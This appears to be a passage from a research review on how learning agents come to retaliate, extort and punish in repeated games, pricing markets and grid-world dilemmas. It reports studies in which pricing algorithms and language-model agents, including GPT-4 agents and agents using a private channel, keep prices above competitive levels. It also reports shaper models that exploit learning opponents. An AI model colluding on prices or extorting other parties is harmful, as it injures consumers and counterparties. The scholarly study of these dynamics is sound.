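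No one has shown that soybeans hold grudges either. In the experiments on single nodules, the plant went on supporting other nodules that housed the same strain, so it was responding to the individual nodule rather than to the strain. If the plant keeps withholding oxygen from a nodule that still isn't fixing nitrogen, it may simply be responding to the nodule's current state. To test for a grudge, an experimenter would have to restore the air and see whether the plant still withheld oxygen after the nodule had resumed fixing nitrogen. The experimenter would also have to rule out damage to the nodule's tissue, which could make the restriction persist.

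## Reinforcement learners that come to retaliate in repeated games and markets

Natural selection produced the soybean's response to idle bacteria, and a programmer could write a similar rule by hand. Reinforcement learners start with no such rule, and in the experiments below their reward is normally just their own payoff, so any retaliation has to come from learning which actions raise that payoff. They cannot fine or injure anyone, so they can retaliate only by ceasing to cooperate or, in a market, by cutting their prices.

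### Why ordinary learners end up defecting

Two ordinary learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually learn to defect in every round. The folk theorem guarantees that a cooperative equilibrium exists when players are patient, but these learners rarely find it because each treats the other as a fixed part of its environment.

Suppose Ann cooperates with probability a after Ben has cooperated and with probability b after he has defected. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ben averages 3a per round if he always cooperates and 1 + 4b if he always defects. At the start of training Ann moves at random, so a and b are both about ½, and Ben averages about 1.5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. He therefore learns to defect, and Ann learns to defect for the same reason.

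Ben would learn to cooperate if Ann retaliated reliably. When a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, he gets 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. But Ann's learning rule doesn't lead her to retaliate reliably. It treats Ben's current behaviour as fixed, and as long as his moves don't depend on hers, she gets more by defecting, whatever he has just done. Retaliation would benefit her only by changing what Ben learns, which her rule doesn't take into account.

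### Learning that takes the other's learning into account

In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its actions to influence what another learning agent learns. An early and influential method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Each player's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

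Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected discounted payoffs. An ordinary learner moves its policy a small step in whatever direction raises its own payoff fastest:

Δθ₁ = α ∇₁V₁,

where α is the size of the step and ∇₁ means the rate of change with respect to θ₁. A LOLA learner assumes that the other player is about to take a step of this kind, Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, and tries to raise the payoff it will get afterwards, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For small steps, that payoff is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁. Working out how it changes with θ₁ gives the LOLA rule:

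Δθ₁ = α ∇₁V₁ + αη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much player 1 would gain from each possible change in player 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how player 1's policy affects player 2's next change. The term therefore favours policies that teach player 2 to behave in ways that benefit player 1. In Ann's case it pushes a up and b down, because Ben then learns to cooperate.

Foerster and colleagues gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and averaged −1.06 per round, although nobody had programmed tit-for-tat or rewarded retaliation. The tit-for-tat figure for ordinary learners was 20.8 per cent, but they averaged −1.98 per round, which means they were defecting almost constantly.

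The next table gives the average payoff of the learner named on the left in a separate set of runs.

| | Against an ordinary learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA learner** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

Switching to LOLA raises a player's payoff whatever learning method the other player uses. When a LOLA learner plays an ordinary learner, the LOLA learner gets −1.28 and the ordinary learner gets −1.54, so LOLA is shaping the other learner for its own benefit rather than for an equal split.

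The basic method requires the other player's exact policy. When LOLA learners had to infer it from observed moves, they cooperated less. Foerster and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents collect red and blue coins. When an agent takes a coin of the other's colour, it gains 1 point and the other loses 2. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA learners chose their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when given the other's policy and about 60 per cent when they had to infer it. The method also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each player tries to shape the other's learning without allowing for the other doing the same.

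### Extortion

Later work explained why two such self-serving learners reach cooperation, and the explanation depends on extortion. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered what they called zero-determinant strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using one can enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extortionate version keeps the player's gain over mutual defection at a fixed multiple of the other's gain:

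s₁ − 1 = χ(s₂ − 1), with χ greater than 1.

For χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited and 7/26 after exploiting the other player, and never cooperates after mutual defection. An opponent who always defects gets 1 per round. If the opponent always cooperates, it gets about 1.91 and the extortioner gets 3.73. Always cooperating is the opponent's best reply, even though the extortioner gets most of the benefit.

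A learner that adjusts only to its own payoff accepts these terms, though a vengeful opponent might refuse them, as people refuse low offers in the ultimatum game.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents to exploit their opponents' learning. Their learning-aware agent plays a long series of games against an ordinary learner, which updates its policy after each game. The learning-aware agent has the record of the whole series and updates its own policy only at the end, to increase its total payoff across all the games. A move that loses points in the second game can therefore become more likely if it makes the opponent cooperate enough in the third to raise the total.

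The ordinary learner updates from a batch of games played in parallel, so a single move in one game has only a small influence on the update. But the update affects every later game in the batch. The learning rule credits each move with the later payoffs from all of these games, and sums the small effects so that they aren't lost in the average. Unlike LOLA, it doesn't need the opponent's policy or the opponent's learning rule.

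Even when these agents started out always defecting, they learned to extort ordinary learners. Two fixed extortioners of the kind described above would end up defecting forever, because neither cooperates after mutual defection. But when Meulemans and colleagues let two extortioners keep learning against each other, both became cooperative. Each faced a policy that rewarded it for cooperating more, and as each adjusted, the unequal terms disappeared.

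Cooperation also depended on the mix of agents. Groups containing both ordinary and learning-aware agents reached it, but groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. An agent that plays against ordinary learners learns that its moves change what they do later, which makes constant defection unattractive. Extortion then becomes unattractive when the agent plays against other extortioners.

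LOLA combines both influences by accident. Each LOLA agent simulates an ordinary learner, but starts the simulation from the other LOLA agent's current policy. If it simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated opponent still behaves much like an extortioner, and the agents come to cooperate. With many steps, the simulated opponent turns into an ordinary learner, so both agents try to extort each other and do badly. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by training a new ordinary learner against a policy from a 20-step LOLA run, and found that the policy extorted the learner.

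### Adapting to an opponent within a single game

All these methods build in some account of how the other player learns. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that a varied set of opponents can replace that built-in account. Its agents are small recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from every earlier round. Each game lasts 100 rounds. In each round, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

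During training, an agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple players with random, fixed probabilities of cooperating. It had to work out which kind of opponent it had from the opponent's moves alone. Weis and colleagues used two learning methods. A2C, a standard method, makes moves more likely when they lead to higher payoffs than expected. In the other method, a network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. Before moving, the agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts its choice towards moves with better simulated results. The network then retrains on the games played this way, so choices that first came from simulation gradually become habits.

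With both methods, the agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up. The agents ended in mutual defection when they were told the opponent's identity at the start of each game, and also when they trained only against another learner. In the second case, the change also replaced the games used in the simulating agents' initial training with random moves, so the A2C agents provide the cleaner comparison. Both results suggest that cooperation depends on agents having to find out during play whom they are facing.

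Weis and colleagues traced the reason in three steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the simple players. It learned to identify each one and adapt to it within a game, for instance by exploiting a player that cooperated regardless.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts within a game can be taught within a game. The simulating extortioner averaged about 0.9 per round, which is well above mutual defection but slightly below mutual cooperation. The A2C extortioner reached about 1.25.
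3. They let two extortioners train against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other in the course of a game, and training then reinforced the cooperative moves.

In the full setup, these steps happen together. Partway through training, agents started games against each other by attempting extortion, then cooperated more. They defected heavily against simple players that didn't reciprocate.

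The third step was less reliable for A2C. Its extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. The games' fixed length is another reason for caution, since a known last round removes a calculating player's usual reason to cooperate. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as long enough to stand in for an endless game because their networks are small. More capable agents might learn to defect near the end, which could then lead them to defect in earlier and earlier rounds.

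### Shaping between language models

Language models can also shape each other if they keep learning while they play. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small Gemma 2 models, with about two billion weights each, to play 20-round games in which each move was a single letter. In the baseline, both models updated after every game and settled into mutual defection, earning 1.00 each per round. In the main experiment, one model, the "shaper", received running totals of earlier outcomes and updated only after a series of five games, by which time its opponent had updated several times.

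In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.10. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly almost to nothing. It did about as well against opponents that began with a 75, 50 or 25 per cent chance of cooperating, though it had to encourage the less cooperative ones for longer. Giving a model the running totals without changing how it learned did not produce the effect.

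The opponent could have secured 1 per round by always defecting, so it ended up worse off than if it had retaliated permanently. Training for its own payoff had removed its resistance to exploitation. This exploitation is harsher than zero-determinant extortion, which leaves a cooperating victim with more than mutual defection would. It works because the victim's learning lags behind the shaper's actions.

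The same technique produced cooperation when the shaper gained from it. After Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation, the shaper averaged 5.88 and the opponent 2.86. In a stag hunt, where two players do best if both choose the riskier option, a shaper raised both players' average from 1.30 to 3.96.

### Price wars between pricing algorithms

In markets, sellers that punish price-cutting can keep prices high without agreeing to do so. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms. Each program could choose among 15 prices, and its state consisted of both firms' last prices. It therefore had 15 × 15 = 225 states and a table of 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each state. The programs used a discount factor of 0.95. They tried random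 prices often at first, then less and less, and took around a million periods to settle.

The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level, the equilibrium of the one-round game. Their profit gain was about 0.85 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for one period. The other program cut its price too, and both returned to the high price over the next few periods. This looks like the punishment-and-forgiveness strategies of the folk theorem, learned by two programs that could communicate only through prices.

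Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and found the same pattern. After a forced cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average from a starting level of about 1.78. The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98 per cent of pairs, after fewer than five periods on average. In 92 per cent of pairs, the undercutting firm lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut.

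### Threat or failure to explore

Some economists think such high prices come from poor exploration rather than a learned threat. A Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. If its estimates for low prices are out of date when it stops experimenting, it may never discover that undercutting would now be more profitable. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that learners that maximized only immediate profit moved to competitive prices once they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Karsten Hansen and colleagues obtained high prices from simpler algorithms that could not punish a rival.

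Calvano and colleagues replied by distinguishing genuine from spurious collusion. Collusion is spurious if prices are high only because the programs have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. They considered the collusion in their 2020 experiment genuine because forcing a program to cut its price led to a price war, and because prices depended on the discount factor, which sets how much weight a program gives to future profits. A threat of future losses should not influence a program that gives the future no weight.

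Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then froze the trained programs and tested them with more than a forced price cut. When they made one program raise its price for a period, which benefits its rival, the rival lowered its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports the same response and suggests that the programs have simply learned to return to their usual price after a disturbance. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the two price tables led back to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 states, so a return to high prices would follow whatever either firm had done.

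A response to a price rise can still be punishment, since Abreu's penal codes punish any departure from the plan, whether or not it hurts anyone. But a punishment scheme also has to make departures unprofitable, and the programs' scheme does so only for the simplest kind. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible strategy against each frozen program, allowing departures from the usual price that last many periods. This strategy raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Both programs were already doing the best they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The programs had not found the better strategies in training and could not find them after they stopped experimenting.

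The programs also coped badly with an opponent that did punish. Matched with a grim-trigger player that began by charging a high price, 77 per cent of them undercut it within four periods and set off permanent competition. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, the average price fell from 67 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13 per cent. They also wrote two working punishment rules by hand, one forgiving and one permanent, in price tables of the same size. This showed that the programs' tables could hold such a rule, even though training hadn't produced one.

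Part of the earlier claim still holds, since a firm that undercuts once and then returns to its old policy usually loses money. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium along the path they followed, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute this. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also stopped their own training at a point set in advance. When they instead trained five pairs until their policies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the gain from the best strategy shrank to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to show how small the gain could become.

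More advanced learners give mixed results. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, a method in which neural networks choose from a continuous range of prices. The learners settled in about 50,000 periods instead of a million, with an average profit gain of about 30 per cent. A forced one-period undercut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of the cases tested, and where it was profitable, the gain was usually tiny. This is weak evidence of learned punishment on its own, because the figure was 41 per cent early in training, when prices were still close to competitive and there was little extra profit to protect. Another method, proximal policy optimisation, reached a profit gain above 80 per cent in about 5,000 periods without punishing its rival, by charging high prices whatever the rival did.

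### Language models that set prices

Language models can arrive at high prices without a million periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods and told each to maximise its long-run profit. In each period, an agent received prices and profits from up to 100 past periods, along with plans and insights it had written for itself. The instructions didn't mention retaliation or cooperation with the other firm. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and they rose further when the prompt repeated the importance of profit than when it mentioned selling more by undercutting the competitor.

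Some of the agents' plans warned against starting a price war, though only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned one. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the games, replaced an agent's plans with one of these warnings, and deleted its insights. Prices were higher than in the original games by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Deleting the insights can't explain the rise, because the same procedure with sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount.

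This is evidence that expecting retaliation influences the agents, but it doesn't show that they would retaliate. To examine that, Fish and colleagues measured how each agent's price followed its rival's. Under the profit-focused prompt, when a rival's price was lower by 1, the agent's price in the next period was about 0.10 lower. Under the other prompt, it was about 0.02 lower. They describe this as consistent with reward and punishment. It is also consistent with ordinary competition, because in this market a firm's most profitable reply to a lower price is to lower its own. Forcing one agent to cut its price and comparing its rival's response with the most profitable one would help to separate the two explanations.

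Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games among three to eight language-model agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a channel, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic reports high prices, but no case in which the others punished an agent for undercutting them. The agents may have been prepared to punish, or they may all have reasoned alike and never needed to.

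To punish a deviation, the agents would also have to notice it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which an agent with poorer market data cannot reliably detect a rival's price cuts, so its threats are not credible and collusion requires more patience. A public list of every price removes this difficulty.

### What the behavioural tests reveal about these learners

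One way to test an agent's motive for retaliating is to see whether it stops when retaliation can no longer influence anyone. The learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues come closest to passing this test. In a series of games against an ordinary learner, they defected little at first, to make the opponent more cooperative while there was still time, and then exploited it towards the end. But the test works poorly for their retaliation, because defecting is the most profitable move in the last round, so a calculating agent and a vengeful one would both defect.

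A LOLA-trained player would fail the test for a different reason. LOLA takes the opponent's response into account during training, but the trained policy is only five probabilities. The player would retaliate in the last round just as in the first, because its policy doesn't depend on the round number. The moves of Weis and colleagues' simulating agents depend partly on a forecast of the next 15 rounds and partly on habits formed from earlier forecasts.

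None of these experiments tested sensitivity to the price of retaliating, which the prisoner's dilemma alone cannot do.

Tit-for-tat policies respond to amends by resuming cooperation when the other player does. The Q-learning programs also return to high prices after a price war, but this is not forgiveness, because they do the same after a rival has raised its price and has nothing to make amends for.

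A frozen LOLA policy or price table responds only to the last round, so it has no record to base a grudge on. The drop in prices when programs met new partners isn't a grudge either. The new partners had done nothing to them, and prices fell because the programs' learned strategies were incompatible.

The recurrent agents of Weis and colleagues could hold a grudge, at least until the end of a game, because they carry the game's whole history. To find out whether they do, an experimenter could have a partner defect for the first ten rounds and then cooperate for eighty, and compare the agent's next move with its move against a partner who had cooperated throughout. If the moves differed, the reason might still be prudence rather than a grudge, because half of the agents' training games were against players whose probabilities never changed, and an early defection by such a player remains evidence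 of what it will do later.

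## Reinforcement learners that are given the power to punish

The learners in the previous section could retaliate only by ceasing to cooperate, which often did not lower their own reward. In other experiments, agents can directly hurt one another, for example with a fine or a beam that removes the target from play. An agent may learn from its own returns that punishing is worthwhile, or the designers may encourage it to punish by adding something to its reward or architecture. The studies differ widely in how much the designers added.

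### Sequential social dilemmas

Many of these experiments use small video games in which agents move around a grid, see part of it as coloured pixels, and collect apples or berries for points. To cooperate in these games, an agent has to learn behaviour that it carries out over hundreds of steps, whereas cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is a single move.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, define when such a game is a sequential social dilemma. Suppose that each of N players follows either a cooperative policy or a defecting one. Let C(k) be the average payoff of a cooperator when k of the other players cooperate, and D(k) the average payoff of a defector in the same situation. The game is a sequential social dilemma if:

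- C(N − 1) > D(0), so that universal cooperation pays better than universal defection;
- C(N − 1) > C(0), so that cooperating with cooperators pays better than cooperating alone; and
- D(k) > C(k) when k is small, when k is large, or both.

Players may defect out of fear if defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate, and out of greed if it does so when many others cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs has both features, since defecting earns 1 instead of 0 against a defector and 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator. A dilemma is also intertemporal if defecting is the best policy over any short enough period.

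Hughes and colleagues used two intertemporal dilemmas with five players each. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and never grow back in an area that the players have stripped bare. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clear waste from its water supply, which earns them nothing directly. In both games a player can fire a beam that subtracts 1 point from its own score and 50 from the score of any player it hits.

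### Why costly punishment is hard to learn

A punisher loses reward immediately, while the benefit comes later and is shared by everyone. Suppose that fining a greedy player in Harvest saves 10 apples, which the five players share equally 100 steps later. At a discount factor of 0.99, which is common in these experiments, the punisher's 2 apples are worth 2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.73 points, when it imposes the fine, which is less than the 1 point it loses by doing so. The bystanders get the same 2 apples without punishing anyone, so they are second-order free-riders.

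If the fine saved 20 apples, it would be worth 1.46 to the punisher, enough to make the fine worthwhile. But the agent would still have to learn this by trial and error, connecting a small gain with something it did 100 steps earlier, with all five players acting in between. Working out which past action caused a reward is called the credit-assignment problem.

Some of the benefit of punishing also depends on the target's learning. One fine barely changes a neural network, so a greedy player changes its behavior only after many fines, often over many games. An ordinary learning rule does not account for this benefit, because it credits an action only with rewards from the same game and treats the other players' behavior as fixed.

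Punishment is particularly hard to learn at the start of training, when agents fire at random and their targets cannot tell which behaviour to avoid. Because the targets don't change their behaviour, firing only lowers the shooter's own reward, and agents stop firing before any of them has learned to punish accurately.

### Removing rivals from a shared orchard

Agents do learn to use a weapon if it benefits them quickly. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put 12 agents in an orchard like the one in Harvest and rewarded them only for apples. The agents used a form of Q-learning with neural networks. Each could fire a beam that took any agent it hit out of the game for 25 steps. Agents lost no points for firing, but aiming took time.

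While apples were plentiful, the agents gained nothing from the beam and soon stopped using it. By about the 900th game, they were picking so efficiently that they stripped the orchard. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. From around the 1,500th game, they discovered that using the beam to remove a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves, and they gradually began using it when apples were more plentiful too. The harvest recovered because some agents were always out of play, so fewer were picking.

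In a second experiment, only one agent had the beam. It kept the others out of part of the orchard, let the fruit there grow back, and collected more apples than the others did. On maps divided into areas with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time.

The agents learned all of this from their own returns. Late in training, an agent got a higher return by using the beam than by not using it, no matter how many others used it. But the group's total return was highest when seven of the 12 agents did not use the beam.

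But the agents removed rivals who might take apples, regardless of what those rivals had done before, so they were not retaliating. Their behavior resembles the proactive aggression that Wiegman contrasts with retaliation. They could hardly have singled out an offender, because all the other agents looked identical and the networks had no memory of earlier moments.

### Envy and guilt as extra rewards

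In Hughes and colleagues' games, agents rewarded only for their own points failed to cooperate, even though they could fine each other. Hughes and colleagues then gave some agents a different reward, based on a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed to describe people's dislike of unequal outcomes:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

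Here rᵢ is the agent's own payoff and the sums run over the other players. The α term lowers the agent's reward when others have more than it does, and the β term lowers it when others have less. Hughes and colleagues describe these as simplified models of envy and guilt. Because players collect apples at different times, the agents compared running totals in which older rewards counted for less.

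A two-player example shows how envy solves the credit-assignment problem. Suppose an agent has 1 point, the other player has 3, α is 5 and β is 0. The agent's reward is 1 − 5 × 2 = −9. If it gives up its 1 point to fine the other player 50, it has no points left, but the other player is no longer ahead, so its reward rises to 0. The fine raises the agent's reward by 9 immediately, even if the other player never changes its behaviour.

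In Harvest, one envious agent among the five was enough to sustain the orchard, because it fined players who picked too much. The fines wasted a great many of the group's points. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, effective policing did not develop, which supports the view that envy helped by rewarding punishment immediately.

Envy did not help in Cleanup, where players have to clean rather than hold back. A fine discourages what the target is doing but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Guilt worked better. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned while the others picked apples.

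In a further experiment, two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that destroyed whatever apples the richer one had not yet collected, but it got no apples by doing so. Ordinary learners left the button alone, while envious agents pressed it.

Hughes and colleagues added the envy term by hand, so it did not evolve as human anger did, and nobody claims that the agents feel it. Strictly, then, it is not a social emotion as defined here. But it does some of what Hirshleifer and Frank thought anger does in people, because it makes an agent accept a loss to harm another when the harm brings no material gain.

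More importantly, the term differs from anger in that it responds to what another player has, regardless of what that player has done. The richer agent in the button experiment had wronged nobody. Jensen and colleagues' chimpanzees reacted more strongly to a theft than to the same loss without a thief, but an agent with this envy term would have the same incentive in both cases. The difference is hard to see in Harvest because players who pick too much also get ahead. The agent would have just as much incentive to punish a player who got ahead by luck.

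The envy term therefore produces spite but not revenge. The experiment is poor evidence that agents learn to punish without anything like an emotion, because they did not police Harvest until the researchers added the envy term. It does show that a substitute for emotion can be very simple.

### Paying agents to enforce rules

Designers can also make punishment profitable by rewarding it. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) used a game with berries in 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point from each berry. Every agent could fire a beam at another agent, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

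One version of the game had no rules. In another, eating the poisonous berry left a mark that the other agents could see, and an agent that hit a marked player received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The mark then disappeared. The last version also marked agents for eating one harmless berry, which added a pointless rule to the useful one.

Without rules, the agents soon stopped firing and never learned to avoid the poison. With a rule, they first became good at hitting marked players and then learned to avoid the forbidden berry. Agents with both the useful rule and the pointless one spent less time poisoned than agents with only the useful rule, and their groups earned significantly more in the third and fourth tenths of training, though not by the end. Some groups with only the useful rule went back to hitting unmarked players, but no groups with both rules did.

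Köster and colleagues attribute this to the extra practice the second rule gave the agents. Breaking either rule left an agent with the same mark, and punishing it earned the same reward, so what agents learned by enforcing one rule carried over to the other. The agents learned from their own returns to recognise and target offenders, but the researchers had decided what counted as an offence and rewarded agents for punishing it.

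In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien went further and gave the whole fine to the punisher. Each agent chose its own move and an action to penalise. If its partner took that action in the same round, the fine passed from the partner to the agent. This is closer to a bet on the partner's move than to retaliation, because the agent chooses before it knows what the partner will do.

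With these fines, two Q-learners reached full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In a common-fund game with 32, 64 or 128 Q-learners, more than 90 per cent cooperated. The fines ranged from 20 to 300 points, while contributing cost at most 1.

One result suggests that the cooperation was fragile. With 64 agents and a fine of 160, about 50 cooperated and penalised defection, about ten cooperated and penalised cooperation, and about four defected and penalised cooperation. Since only about one agent in 16 defected, penalising defection earned an average of 10 points per round, while penalising cooperation would have earned 150. If the agents who penalised defection had all switched to the more profitable option, cooperating would no longer have been the better choice. For the two-player game, Schmid and colleagues suggest that learning settles on cooperation because the agents explore less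 and less, and the same may be true here.

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tested whether agents need to be rewarded for punishing. Five agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, for ten rounds with each partner, and could punish after every round. Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. An agent that punished a defector received either 7 points, for a net loss of 3, or 12 points, for a net gain of 2. Punishing a defector also improved an agent's public reputation, and in some versions agents could choose partners by reputation.

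All the populations became cooperative when just punishment led to a net gain, but none learned to punish or became cooperative when it led to a net loss. In nature, a good reputation might compensate a punisher by attracting better partners, but here the prospect of better partners did not make up for a loss of 3 points.

Dasgupta and Musolesi used the profitable version to compare direct punishment, by an agent's own partner, with third-party punishment, by an agent outside the pair. At first, direct punishers often punished cooperators, and defection remained common until about the 350th of 2,000 episodes. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation, and combining the two produced the most cooperation in the least time. But populations with only direct punishment ended with the highest total earnings, because they learned to stop punishing cooperators, while the other populations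 never entirely stopped.

Choosing partners made direct punishers more cooperative and smoothed out swings between defection and punishment, but it slightly delayed cooperation in populations that used third-party punishment. In every version with partner choice, the agents learned to choose cooperators nearly all the time.

### A motive to punish as the group does

Köster and colleagues fixed the rules of their game in advance, but *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) let each group develop its own. Every agent had a second neural network that learned, from a record of all the punishments in the group, to predict which situations led to punishment. An agent got a bonus for punishing when its network predicted that the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when the network predicted that the group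 would not.

In one game, 16 agents could plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. The group did best if everyone planted the same colour, but half the agents preferred red and half green. Each agent took on the colour it had last planted and could turn grey after eating, so free-riders were easy to recognise. Agents could also fire a beam that froze its target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards took 10 points from the target and removed it for another 25 steps.

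Agents with the extra motive were more likely to settle on one colour than ordinary learners, and they earned more even after losses from punishment. The improvement came from whom they hit, since they did not fire more often in this game.

Ordinary learners had also hit each other, partly to compete for food. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first pattern the prediction networks learned may have been as simple as hitting an agent that might take a nearby berry. The extra motive then amplified whatever pattern had appeared by chance. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. Similarly, punishment can stabilise almost any custom in Boyd and Richerson's model.

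Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the prediction networks partway through. When they let the training continue in a second game, the group's early gains faded. One possible reason is that once punishment has eliminated an offence, the network gets no more examples of it and stops classifying it as an offence.

### Experiments from 2026

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave several kinds of learner a punishing action and confirmed that learned punishment is still unreliable, as it often failed to produce cooperation. In the game of red and blue coins on which Foerster and colleagues had tested LOLA, agents based on Vinitsky and colleagues' design ended up punishing every action to earn the bonus and never learned to collect coins.

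Tang and colleagues' own method takes the decision to punish away from the learner. Each agent has a network that learns which of another player's actions would hurt the agent most. When the other player takes a harmful enough action, a formula sets the probability of a fine and its size. The agents then learn to play with these fines in place.

Their analysis of the common-fund game shows why this makes learning easier. Suppose that five players can each contribute 1, and the fund triples the contributions and shares them equally. A contributor gets back 3/5, so it loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a non-contributor an amount d, contributing pays better when

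4d > 0.4, or d > 0.1.

The cost of punishing does not appear in this condition because a player's formula makes it punish others whether or not it contributes, so the cost doesn't affect that choice. In simulations, the players needed somewhat larger fines, and all of them contributed once d was at least 0.3.

Agents learn to withhold help more easily than they learn to give up reward to harm others. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired 500 Q-learners at random for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent saw only its own reputation and its partner's, either good or bad. Under a rule called stern judging, an agent gets a good reputation if it cooperates with a partner whose reputation is good or defects against one whose reputation is bad. Otherwise it gets a bad reputation.

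The agents learned to cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. This is retaliation on behalf of strangers, since the agent usually wasn't the victim of the act that gave its partner a bad reputation. Unlike imposing a fine, defecting always earns the punisher a higher reward in the current round. Cooperation collapsed under most of the other reputation rules that Chiva Gil shows.

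Costly punishment does appear when an evolutionary process searches for rules for a whole group. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules evolved this way with rules that agents wrote by deliberating. In one of its games, an agent could pay 1 token to take 3 from another. The 30 deliberating groups proposed penalties for the simulation or an overseer to administer, and none proposed that agents pay to punish each other. The evolved rules did include costly punishment by peers. A plausible reason is that a rule for the whole group can be judged by its effect on everyone, whereas a single learner counts only its own payoff.

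### What was learned and what was built in

None of these experiments shows that agents trained only on the game's ordinary payoffs learn to keep punishing offenders when punishing lowers their own payoff. The agents learned to use a harmful action when it quickly benefited them or when the designers had made it rewarding.

| Study | What a punisher gains or loses at once | What the designers supplied | What the agents learned from their returns |
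|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Loses a little time, but faces one rival fewer | Only the beam | To drive rivals away from apples |
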